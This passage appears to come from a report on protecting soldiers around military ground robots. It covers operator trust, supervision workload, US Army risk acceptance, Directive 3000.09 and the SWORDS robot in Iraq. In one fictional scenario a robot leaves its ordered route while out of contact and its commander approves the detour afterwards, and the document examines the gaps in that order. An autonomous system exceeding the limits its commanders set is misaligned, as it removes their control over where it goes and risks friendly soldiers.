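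## Supervising robots and trusting them to the right degree

An operator who has to approve every shot protects friendly soldiers only if he takes the time to look and is willing to refuse. Both depend on how far he trusts the robot and how much else he has to do. The soldiers beside the robot also judge how far to trust it whenever they decide how close to stand.

### Two errors that both injure soldiers

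*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls relying too much on a machine "misuse" and neglecting a useful one "disuse". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the attitudes behind these errors "over-trust" and "under-trust". An operator who over-trusts a robot may miss its malfunctions, while one who under-trusts it doesn't use everything it can do and often makes more work for himself.

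The inequality for a supply run shows how much harm each error does. In the earlier example, the risk was 2% if soldiers made the trip themselves. If they sent a robot, it was 0.6% from the trips they still had to make when the robot failed. Suppose robot A also injures its own side on 0.1% of jobs, and robot B, which has bad brakes, does so on 3%. The table gives the expected number of casualties in 1,000 jobs, counting one casualty for each job in which anyone is hurt.

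| | Unit sends the robot | Unit sends soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 7 | 20 |
| Robot B | 36 | 20 |

Relying on B leads to 16 extra casualties, and refusing to use A leads to 13. The soldiers are hurt just as badly in either case, but refusing may look like the careful choice because the enemy causes the extra casualties and nobody blames the robot.

Individual soldiers make the same errors. A rifleman relies on a parked robot too much if he sleeps against its tracks because it has never moved at night. A wounded man who refuses to let a robot carry him out may be relying on it too little, if it is his safest way out.

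### How trust forms and breaks

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, described trust as an attitude that matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They based it on what the machine does, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A soldier beside a cargo robot usually knows only what it does. Lee and See also argued that trust should match the machine's real ability and vary with it. A soldier who trusted a robot this way might rely on its steering on a dry track, rely on it less in tall grass, and not rely on its turret at all.

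A robot's performance and attributes seem to matter most to whether people trust it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock and colleagues, 2011) pooled the available experiments and found that these factors did more to build trust than the person's characteristics or the surroundings. However, the average correlation between trust and all the factors examined was only 0.26, so much of the variation in trust remained unexplained. A study by the Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida suggested that a robot's reliability may matter more than its reasoning (U.S. Army, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*).

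Personal experience is a poor guide to rare dangers. A soldier who has watched a robot make 20 runs without hurting anybody will probably feel sure it is safe, but 20 clean runs are consistent with an injury rate as high as 14% per run. One frightening failure can then make him trust the robot too little, as when SWORDS, an early armed robot, lost the confidence of its intended users.

People also grow to trust a robot for reasons unrelated to its performance. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply robot that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a software quirk makes it favour a familiar radio beacon. The soldiers might conclude that it has bonded with him and treat it like the platoon's dog. Their mistake is harmless until the sergeant goes on leave and somebody assumes the robot will still keep clear of the group.

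RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army on combining soldiers with AI, notes that in the best small units a soldier can recognise a comrade's silhouette and gait in the dark. It expects civilian lessons about working with machines to need substantial adaptation for such units. One difficulty is that soldiers can learn little about a robot from its familiar silhouette, because a software update may change how it moves without changing how it looks.

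### Following a robot that has already gone wrong

The best-known experiment on over-reliance, reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), took place at Georgia Tech. A robot led 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room, and for half of them it went into the wrong room on the way. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When each volunteer came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the door they had come in by.

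All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including those who had watched it make mistakes minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most volunteers still did not leave the way they had come in.

If 13 out of 13 people follow a faulty robot, the true share of similar people who would do so is probably above 79%. Soldiers may behave differently from these volunteers, who were mostly students with no training on the robot. The volunteers were also never in danger, and some may have guessed that the smoke was fake. In the main experiment, following the robot was not an obviously bad decision, since it pointed towards a real exit and its earlier mistake had delayed them only a little.

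The result is still a warning for any unit that plans to walk behind a robot. Infantry following one through smoke along a cleared lane in a minefield have the same reasons to keep following it. They cannot see well, they are in a hurry, and the robot appears to be on the right route. If its position estimate drifts by two metres, they may still follow it, even if they have seen it drift in training.

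In the Georgia Tech team's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. A National Academies review of the Army Research Laboratory's work notes that volunteers behave differently depending on whether they feel at risk. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), which has a US Army co-author, compares how separate groups behave when given a security task with robots in a virtual world or a real one. An assessor should be wary of simulator results about trust until the difference between virtual and real-world behavior is better understood.

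### Measuring trust

Researchers measure trust by asking people and watching them. A soldier might rate on a questionnaire, from 1 to 7, how much he could depend on the robot. An observer might record how often he overrides it, how long he watches it before looking away, or how close he stands to it.

How soldiers rate a robot often doesn't match how they use it. A soldier may rate a robot poorly and still follow it because his sergeant ordered him to, or because he has no time to think of anything better. Another may rate it highly but constantly override it because he enjoys driving. Behaviour matters more for safety, because a low rating doesn't protect people in front of the gun if the soldier follows the robot anyway. Questionnaires can help explain the behaviour, and they may reveal doubts that soldiers have not yet acted on.

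Measuring trust by how often operators accept a robot's suggestions can also mislead. Suppose a robot makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two operators each accept 80 of them. The first accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, while the second accepts 76 right ones and 4 wrong ones. Both accept suggestions as often as the robot is right, but the first is no better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and he accepts four times as many wrong ones as the second. Testers therefore need to make the robot wrong on purpose in some trials and count acceptances separately for right and wrong suggestions.

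The Army Research Laboratory has spent years developing better measures of trust. With West Point, it put cadets through a gunnery task in a simulator that ran the real robot's software. According to the U.S. Army, it collected questionnaires and data on the cadets' behaviour, performance, communications and physiology. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of trust measures at a 2020 live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, where crews worked with armed robots.

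These studies are small. A 2018 live-fire exercise described by the Army Research Laboratory involved two crews, one of soldiers and one of marines. AFCEA's *Assessing Communications of Humans and Autonomous Systems* cites a laboratory researcher who says that most studies cover two to four people and one autonomous system, whereas a platoon has 20 or 30 soldiers and several systems. The crews also control the robot themselves. Far less seems to be known about how much the riflemen next to it trust it, when they have no screen and may have had no training.

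### How many robots one person can watch

Armies would like one soldier to control many robots. Whether he can depends on how long each robot can run without him (N) and how long he has to spend on it when it needs him (I). The most he could handle is

N/I + 1

An operator can handle only one purely remote-controlled robot, because it can run for almost no time without him. If a self-driving robot runs for nine minutes on average and then needs him for one, he can handle at most ten. Switching between robots also takes time. If he needs 30 seconds to work out where the next robot is and who is near it, each turn takes 1.5 minutes and the limit falls to seven.

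Even that is too optimistic, because several robots can get stuck at once. This table keeps the averages of nine minutes and one minute, but assumes that both times vary randomly and that the robots get stuck independently.

| Robots for one operator | Calls for help that have to wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 6 seconds |
| 4 | 29% | 21 seconds |
| 8 | 64% | 75 seconds |
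| 10 | 78% | 2 minutes |

A robot that kept driving at 15 km/h during a 21-second wait for help would travel about 88 metres unsupervised. It should therefore stop when it calls for help, unless it is carrying a casualty or stopping would be dangerous for another reason.

Robots in the same sector also tend to get stuck at the same time. If jamming or a snowstorm stops all four, the last one waits about three minutes for the operator's help. And while the operator is guiding one robot round a crater, he may not see a soldier walk in front of another robot. A sensible rule is to give a robot its own operator whenever friendly soldiers are close to it, and to let one person watch several robots only on empty stretches.

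### The American trials of 2024 and 2026

DVIDS (2024), the American military's news service, reports that a US Army cavalry troop used two control vehicles to run four robotic combat vehicles on reconnaissance and security missions in July 2024. Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, who commanded the Army's armour school, said the platoon had needed a third control vehicle to operate effectively. The troop used three when it went to the National Training Center in September.

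According to Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*, the Army had already tried two control vehicles for four robots at Fort Carson in 2020. That ratio was still too ambitious in 2024, although the 2020 robots were stand-ins built on old armoured personnel carriers. Attention may not have been the only problem in 2024, because Chalfont said the third vehicle was also added to help with working across several radio networks. DVIDS gives no count of errors or near misses, so it is unclear whether the shortage ever put anyone in danger.

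A control vehicle also holds several people. Colonel Scott Shaw, who directed development work at Fort Moore, told DVIDS that in some cases the Army had two soldiers for each robot and was working towards one soldier for many robots.

The most recent evidence is an Army Research Laboratory study of September 2026, which Military Times describes. For two weeks, 13 soldiers in a simulation operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared set of small air-launched drones. They fought a human-controlled enemy. The soldiers adapted quickly, found effective ways to coordinate, and reported that their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

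This is encouraging, but 13 soldiers with two ground robots are very different from one soldier with many. Even if none of the 13 was overloaded, up to about 21% of similar soldiers could be. If they worked as a single team throughout, the finding about coordination comes from only one team. The soldiers rated their own workload, and an operator who forgets about one of his robots may feel less busy. The robots were simulated, so they could not hurt anyone, and there is no sign that the study measured how often they endangered friendly soldiers. Military Times reports that another of the laboratory's studies, on reconnaissance, listed trust, communications, shared understanding and mental load as subjects that need more research.

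Plans already go further than these results. Spider's Web's *Jedna załoga, cztery wyrzutnie. Amerykanie robotyzują artylerię* (2026), a Polish report on an American rocket-artillery system called DeepFires, says that one small crew should eventually control up to four self-driving launchers and several ammunition robots. In the 2026 exercise, the crew controlled one launcher and one ammunition robot, which both followed the crew's vehicle. DARPA's four-robot team at Fort Knox is closer to the goal, since the robots did all their own driving and detecting. Tom's Hardware reports that serving soldiers were due to take part in more tests in December 2026. Those tests should give better evidence about the workload than a demonstration by the developers.

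In an analysis summarised by Military Times, retired Colonel Dave Rowland and retired Command Sergeant Major Brian Hester argue that a brigade can't use robots in large numbers if each one needs a soldier to control it continuously. They are surely right about this, so more supervision will consist of approving what software proposes.

### When approval becomes routine

Suppose one operator watches four turrets. Each sends him an alert once a minute, and he needs 20 seconds to check each picture properly. An hour of alerts would take him 80 minutes to check, so he has to approve some without looking or leave some unanswered. If he checks half and approves the rest without looking, half of the software's mistakes get through.

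A soldier supervising a robot may stop checking the software's alerts even when he has time. If one alert in 100 is wrong, he has to check 99 correct ones for each mistake he could catch. Each correct alert makes the next check feel more pointless, so better software can make him worse at catching the errors that remain.

Pressure for speed adds to this. CBS News (2026) reports that during an American exercise in Morocco, a targeting decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes with the help of AI. A person approved the target before the artillery fired. The report does not include how long he spent checking it, which an assessor would need to know before relying on his approval as a safeguard.

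### Practice with faulty robots

One remedy is to let soldiers experience robot failures in training before they face one in combat. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this approach in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but the training did not remove the risk completely. The Georgia Tech result suggests that watching a robot fail does little if people have not practised what to do instead.

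Training could include a robot that ignores a stop command, a turret that swings off its bearing with the gun unloaded, and alerts that show a friendly soldier. Airports similarly insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans and record whether screeners notice them. Instructors should not make robots fail so often that soldiers learn to avoid reliable ones.

Current courses seem to focus on subjects other than robot malfunctions. *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026) describes a three-week American pilot course that covers the robots' capabilities and limitations, radio spectrum, ethics, and three planning exercises against a thinking enemy. The published outline includes no practice with a malfunctioning robot. The course is for officers and senior sergeants, so the riflemen who will stand nearest the robot have to learn from them.

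### Displays of confidence

Another remedy is to show the operator the software's estimate of how likely each figure is to be an enemy. If one is marked 95% and another 60%, he can better decide which to spend his 20 seconds checking. The estimates help only if they are accurate, meaning that about 95 of every 100 figures marked 95% are enemies. Detectors tuned in one place can do much worse in another, and a display that still shows 95% in unfamiliar snow, when the true likelihood is lower, would encourage the over-reliance it is meant to prevent.

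The evidence on supervision and trust is weaker than the evidence on training. The Army and University of Central Florida study suggests that explaining a robot's reasoning may increase trust less than making the robot reliable. In August 2026 the Army Research Laboratory demonstrated spoken-style commands and shared maps intended to reduce soldiers' workload, but ExecutiveGov reports no measurements of whether they did. Displays also don't help a soldier who cannot see the screen.

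### Limits on what the robot may decide

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" as an alternative to "meaningful human control", which they define as an operator watching the system directly and being able to step in. They argue that such control fails when the enemy jams the operator's link to the robot, and that it gives up much of the benefit of autonomy. Under meaningful human command, a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission, and the robot works out how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust is impossible because a machine cannot trust anyone, so the commander has to rely on justified confidence in the robot.

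They illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A soldier lies unconscious during a battle, and aircraft cannot reach him. The commander asks a self-driving robot for routes, and it offers three: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one that may be blocked, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the second. He tells the robot to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the travel time.

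On the way, the robot raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2% to 3%. It then finds a fallen tree across the track. The detour would add 7%, so the robot messages the commander, but the message does not get through. The robot takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message when the robot is partway along the detour and approves what it is already doing.

Hepworth and colleagues treat this as sensible initiative by the robot, and for this casualty it probably was. On a one-hour trip, 5% is 3 minutes and 7% is 4.2 minutes, and an extra 72 seconds was better than leaving him beside a fallen tree. But the order did not specify whether the limit covered the slowdown and the detour together, which would come to 9% or 10%. It also did not specify what to do if nobody answered, so the software decided that itself.

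A limit that lapses when the link drops gives no protection when nobody can supervise the robot. The detour could have led the robot into a friendly patrol that did not expect it. Commanders could avoid this by giving the robot one list of limits it may exceed when out of contact, such as those on travel time or battery reserve, and another of limits it may never break, such as bans on entering an occupied position or arming a gun.

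The robot's success in the scenario is invented, so it is not evidence that the method works. Comparing three routes by time, exposure, energy use and risk of breakdown is also a lot to ask of the commander in the middle of a firefight. After the mission, the robot uses the experience to improve its own software, which could invalidate the tests that justified his confidence.

Fixed limits do have one advantage over training and displays, because engineers can test them without predicting how a tired soldier will behave. They could cut the link at 300 points on varied routes and check whether the robot ever crosses a forbidden line. If it never did, the failure rate would probably be below 1% in conditions like the test's.

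The limits on a robot also have to protect friendly soldiers. A Cipher Brief column on the authority that commanders might give to autonomous systems uses the example of an order to identify and destroy targets in a defined area where no civilians are present. That condition would not rule out an attack on a friendly patrol in the area.

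## Approving a robot for use and accepting the remaining risk

Brakes, arc limits and supervision all leave some risk, so before a robot works among soldiers, someone has to decide that the remaining risk is worth taking. This decision is called risk acceptance when a named official makes it formally. The US Army's procedure is the best documented.

### From the maker's report to a signature

This hypothetical example follows the steps the US Army uses to approve a robot. Suppose a manufacturer offers the Army a robot with a machine gun on a turret that swings round to face forward whenever the power comes on.

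The maker and the Army's programme office first write a safety assessment report. It lists each hazard, what the engineers did about it and how much risk they think remains. For the turret, the engineers added a switch that cuts power to the motor while the ammunition box is open, and they rate the remaining risk as Medium.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is independent of the programme office, reviews the report and the test data. If it is satisfied, it issues a safety release. Soldiers may not use the robot in a test without this release, which comes with restrictions, such as keeping everyone three metres away at power-up. The command has cleared the CODiAQ, the four-legged robot with a grenade launcher, for operational tests, but that clearance does not cover combat.

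In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the robot in conditions as close to combat as the range allows, and they do things the engineers did not expect. Here the lid of the ammunition box rattles on rough ground and keeps cutting power to the turret, so the crew tapes down the lid switch.

The command then writes a safety confirmation for the officials who decide on fielding. It covers whether the robot met its safety requirements, which hazards remain and what limits should apply. In this case, the command reports that crews defeat the switch and that the turret is a Serious risk. The programme can redesign the lid and test again, or ask an official to accept the risk. The risk level determines how senior that official must be.

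| Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| High | The Army's acquisition executive, an assistant secretary |
| Serious | The programme executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager |

A representative of the future users also has to agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. The Army can then release the robot to units, with the remaining restrictions included in the robot's manuals and training.

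The way risk is calculated can change who must accept it. A hazard may be rated Serious per trip but High over the robot's whole life, so the choice of unit can decide whether an executive officer or an assistant secretary signs. Officials also accept risks one hazard at a time. Suppose a robot has 15 separate hazards, each with a 0.09% chance over its life of leaving somebody partially disabled. Each is a Medium risk, so the programme manager can accept all 15. Together they carry about a 1.3% chance of such an injury, and a single hazard with that probability would be rated High. An assessor should therefore ask for the total risk from all the hazards.

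The officials in the table know the design well, which is a good reason to have them sign. But they are also responsible for delivering the robot on time, which makes the test command's separate view more valuable. None of them will stand beside the robot. The commander whose soldiers will work around it makes his own decision for each mission, using the Army's ordinary risk assessment form, and riskier missions need a more senior commander's approval.

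### What Directive 3000.09 adds

Some weapons also need approval at a much higher level. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the directive's main definitions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

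A turret that tracks people and waits for a human to approve each shot is therefore semi-autonomous. The grenade launcher that Makar described is probably autonomous if it fires at whatever moves inside a wood, because an operator who only draws the boundary has hardly selected a specific group of targets. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

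Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic operational tests. Autonomous weapons generally also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The Pentagon's under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that a working group collects the information for the senior reviewers, who still make the decision.

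The directive aims to prevent what it calls unintended engagements. In the 2012 wording, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the term covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, which includes friendly soldiers.

The directive still leaves two gaps for someone judging the safety of friendly soldiers. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as a self-driving cargo robot that could run people over. It also exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised autonomous weapons that defend an uncrewed vehicle by firing at objects rather than people. A gun that protects a cargo robot by shooting down drones could qualify for this exemption, even if infantry are walking beside it. An assessor therefore can't treat the directive as the main safeguard, though the ordinary safety steps would still apply in both cases.

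The directive does not ban autonomous systems either, although Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department interpreted the original version as a bureaucratic barrier to them.

Its future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No updated version appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 text is the safest guide, but anyone approving an armed robot should check with the department first.

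A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that an update that significantly reduced safeguards would risk friendly fire. His first question was how the new directive would prevent it. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such an incident, since a host country might respond by restricting American bases.

The order still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, with testing and verification. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon applied this to robots, a maker could no longer materially change a turret's software after the tests without that approval. The safety of friendly soldiers depends more on whether the policy update keeps the senior reviews, which the order does not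 settle.

### Ukraine's shorter route, and Britain's duty holders

Ukraine's defence ministry approves robots through codification. After trials, the ministry enters the robot in the military supply catalogue and authorises its use, so units can buy it with state money. Wartime rules have simplified the procedure. The ministry's announcement of the Droid TW did not list the remaining hazards, so much of the checking falls to the brigades, which in practice also take on any remaining risk.

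Delay can also endanger soldiers, although this approach looks reckless beside the American procedure. Suppose an army has 1,000 supply jobs a month and a new robot that has a 10% chance of having bad brakes and is otherwise sound. A sound robot injures someone on its own side on 0.01% of jobs, and one with bad brakes does so on 3%. Either kind fails on 30% of jobs, and soldiers then have to make the trip. A six-month review would certainly find bad brakes, but soldiers would carry the supplies in the meantime. Without the review, the army would take two months to notice bad brakes and withdraw the robot.

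| Risk of a casualty if soldiers go | Expected casualties prevented by skipping the review | Expected casualties caused by skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% per job | 75 | 3 |
| 0.1% per job | 3.2 | 5.9 |

The army should field the robot at once if the figure is 2%, but wait if it is 0.1%. All the figures are invented, but they show why a procedure that suits the roads around Pokrovsk would be a poor one for an army at peace. They also assume that the army notices the bad brakes within two months, so fast approval makes accident reporting more important.

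Britain gives more of the responsibility to commanders, who are closer to the soldiers at risk than acquisition officials are. A programme team writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. If an activity could kill people, officers known as duty holders, who are part of the chain of command, are personally responsible for keeping the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they can't, they must stop the activity or refer it to someone more senior.

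A safety case can be worthless if the people writing it have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the team that prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. People could easily make the same assumption about a robot that has completed thousands of supply runs without an accident.

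Britain's AI rules call for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's AI principles call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, according to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The American directive also uses "appropriate". A commander can learn from these phrases that a human must remain responsible, but not how far his soldiers should stay from the robot.

### SWORDS: certified, sent to Iraq and kept behind sandbags

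In the summer of 2007 the US Army sent three armed robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq. Each was a TALON, a tracked bomb-disposal robot, fitted with an M249 light machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. The Army had spent three years developing them at Picatinny Arsenal with Foster-Miller, the TALON's maker. Magnuson recalls in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that their use seemed obvious in a largely urban war, because a robot could go round corners or enter buildings before the soldiers.

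In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, a 2008 report for the magazine National Defense, Magnuson found that the armed robots in Iraq were in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, a vice president at Foster-Miller, told him that senior Army leaders had not been comfortable sending the robots on combat missions, for safety reasons. Quinn thought this defeated the purpose and asked, "why not just put it on a tripod". Each robot cost $230,000, according to Strange Horizons.

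Kevin Fahey, who was in charge of the Army's ground combat programmes, gave its explanation at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that spring. He said that the turret had moved without a command and that the gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed the pace of development, because the Army had ordered SWORDS as an urgent need and had not engineered it thoroughly.

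Cynthia Black, a spokesperson for Foster-Miller, told Wired's defence blog Danger Room that the reports of the gun moving without a command were "an urban legend" (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded*). She confirmed three uncommanded movements but said they all happened before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006.

| Cause of the movement | Fix that the maker described |
|---|---|
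| A loose wire | Redundant wiring on every circuit |
| A broken solder joint | Double soldering |
| An overheating motor, which the robot shut off on a 45-degree slope, so that it slid backwards | None mentioned |

The first two fixes are sound because they make the fault less likely. The third movement happened after the robot had been running on the slope for two and a half hours, when a feature that protected the motor left nothing to hold the vehicle. A brake that engages whenever the motor loses power would be the natural remedy. An overheating motor on such a steep hill is rare, but a robot that slides backwards could crush a soldier sheltering behind it.

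Black and Fahey may have been describing the same events. Fahey did not say when the turret moved, so he could have meant the incidents before 2006, and two of Black's three could have involved the turret. Another movement may also have occurred later that the company did not know about or did not mention. Black's account has far more technical detail than Fahey's, which is an official's recollection, but Fahey had less reason to protect the robot's reputation. The public evidence does not settle whether they meant the same events, but nobody was hurt in either account.

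A false story then spread much further than either account. Popular Mechanics, which had a reporter at the same conference, wrote that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately. Patel (2008) repeated this on the technology site Engadget on 10 April, in *Army brings armed robots home from Iraq over control issues*. The next day, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) described a thwarted rebellion by robots. But Fahey told Danger Room in an email that SWORDS was still deployed, and Gizmodo published a correction, *Combat robots not being withdrawn from Iraq*. Popular Mechanics later complained that nobody had explained the robot's "technical issues" or its loss of funding, according to an extract in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*.

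If Black's dates are right, Foster-Miller had fixed the wiring faults and the robot had passed certification before it went to Iraq, but Army leaders still would not let it move among soldiers. Certification meant that the robot met certain requirements. It did not oblige anyone to use the robot, and the people who would have had to answer for an accident evidently did not find it convincing.

Keeping the three robots behind sandbags also prolonged their confinement, because the Army could not learn from stationary robots whether a moving one was safe. Quinn pointed out that the Army needed more robots to train with before it could work out tactics for them. The Army had authorised 80 more, but its acquisition office did not seek the money.

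### Commanders' doubts, and the replies

A commander answers for deaths in his unit, but he can't inspect the robot software that may cause one. He can't inspect the flight software of the helicopters that carry his soldiers either, though a helicopter's crew shares the danger and most helicopter models have flown for many thousands of hours. He can judge the robot's risk without reading its code if he knows which software version the testers examined, how close people stood to the robot, which hazards remain and who accepted them.

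The commander also needs to know what he will be blamed for. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) quotes Representative Don Bacon saying at a hearing on AI that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what." For a ground robot, it would be fair for the official who signed for the risk to answer for a fault in the design, and for the commander to answer for using the robot outside its limits. Without such a division, a sensible officer will refuse the robot, since he would be blamed for a decision that others made.

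Terrain is another source of doubt, because a robot that passed its tests in the New Mexico desert may behave differently in wet woodland. Testers can cover more conditions but not all of them, and the commander can fill part of the gap with a rehearsal on the terrain where his unit will operate. If a steep bank makes the robot slide on one run in five, ten runs have an 89% chance of revealing the problem. But ten runs have only a 1% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, so a rehearsal can add to the formal tests but can't replace them.

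Makers earn money when armies trust their robots, and independent testing is the obvious check on that incentive. A serious accident would hurt the maker too, and Fahey feared that one bad incident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. But that loss would fall on the whole industry and might come years later, whereas the contract brings in money now. Buyers could partly address this problem by requiring in the contract that the maker hand over its complete failure logs.

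The strongest argument against a commander's reluctance to approve a robot is that refusing it also leads to deaths. An army can keep officials aware of those deaths by requiring them to explain refusals as carefully as approvals.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth signed a Pentagon memo on 28 September 2026 telling commanders to weigh the risk of delaying a counter-drone weapon alongside the risk of using it. Every rejected request requires a signed explanation, and approvers must issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk.

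The memo would be a reasonable model for ground robots, though it does not cover them in general. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the department's release, which rules out a second safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If armies applied that rule to ground robots, they would have to count moving a robot from an empty road to a place beside a rifle squad as a new use.

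### Conditions a commander can set

A commander who is unsure about a robot does not have to choose between refusing it and letting it go anywhere. He can limit how long soldiers spend near it. Suppose a robot moves without a command once in every 500 hours, and one such movement in ten injures someone if soldiers are within reach. On a four-hour mission with a squad beside it throughout, the chance of an injury is

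4/500 × 1/10 = 0.08%

If soldiers come within reach of the robot only for ten minutes, to unload it, the chance falls by a factor of 24, to about 0.003%. The robot is still just as faulty, but the commander can reduce the danger this way without knowing anything about the software.

The distance soldiers keep from a moving robot should allow for its speed and its lost-link time-out. At 15 km/h with a two-second time-out, the robot can travel 11 metres after losing its link, so a 25-metre rule leaves a margin on firm ground. Soldiers would come closer only after the operator had confirmed that the robot had stopped.

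Such a rule does not protect soldiers from a machine gun, which has a range of hundreds of metres. For that, the commander has to control where the gun can point. He can place the robot so that its steel stops keep the turret from pointing at his own positions, forbid turning the hull while the robot is armed, and choose a landmark at which it must cease fire before the infantry pass.

He can also restrict its role. He might accept the cargo version and refuse the armed one, or let the robot evacuate only casualties who would die waiting for a stretcher party. He can require that each robot near his soldiers has its own operator, and that nobody installs new software during an operation.

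Confidence can then grow in stages.

| Stage | What the robot may do | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry supplies on empty routes and meet soldiers only when stopped | Find out why it failed or moved unexpectedly, and fix it |
| 2 | Drive past soldiers at walking pace | Complete 150 runs in a row without an uncommanded movement |
| 3 | Travel with a squad, unarmed | Complete another 150 in the squad's usual terrain |
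| 4 | Carry an unloaded gun, then fire it from a fixed position away from the squad | Check every turret movement against the operator's commands |
| 5 | Support a moving squad with fire | Review after every operation |

The 150 runs come from counting uncommanded movements instead of injuries. Showing with 95% confidence that injuries happen on fewer than 0.2% of runs would take about 1,500 runs without one. But if at most one uncommanded movement in ten injures someone, it is enough to show that the movements happen on fewer than 2% of runs, which takes about 150 runs without one. The smaller number is valid only if the one-in-ten assumption holds, and nobody should assume a rate that low for a loaded gun. After any uncommanded movement, the robot should go back a stage until somebody finds the cause.

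SWORDS stayed in a fixed position behind sandbags in Iraq, with no published plan for expanding its use. With a staged plan, the Army would have known what evidence it needed before letting the robot leave that position, and Foster-Miller would have known what to fix.

Conditions on a robot's use can make it less useful. If the commander keeps a load-carrying robot so far from the squad that soldiers have to carry their own packs, he has removed the benefit along with the danger. Soldiers under fire will also ignore a rule that gets in their way, as the crew with the taped switch did. A few conditions that everyone can remember will probably protect soldiers better than a long list, and the commander should decide in advance who may lift those conditions.

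### Fewer testers and a deadline

Several decisions in 2025 and 2026 made it harder to gather the evidence needed to approve a robot. In May 2025 Hegseth cut DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its former size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The Army's test command is a separate organisation and still issues the safety releases. But DOT&E published the results for the small SUGV robot showing how far reliability can fall once soldiers take over its operation, and a smaller office will probably produce fewer such reports.

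The Army also cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2025, a year after a cavalry troop tried out prototypes with their control vehicles. Army leaders said it cost too much, particularly for a vehicle that a cheap drone could destroy. They did not cite danger to friendly soldiers. The trials' lessons about supervising several robots remain useful, but whatever they showed about the vehicle's own safety helps little with its successors.

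Those successors have come quickly. In Defense Daily's *Army To Solicit Industry's Prototype Proposals This Summer*, Colonel Ken Bernier, the Army's project manager for autonomous robots, describes a new effort that gives companies "problem statements" instead of strict requirements. This should let companies offer designs the Army would not have thought of. It could also leave testers without a required figure to test a robot against, such as the 42 hours the SUGV had to run between aborts. Assessors may have to set such a figure themselves.

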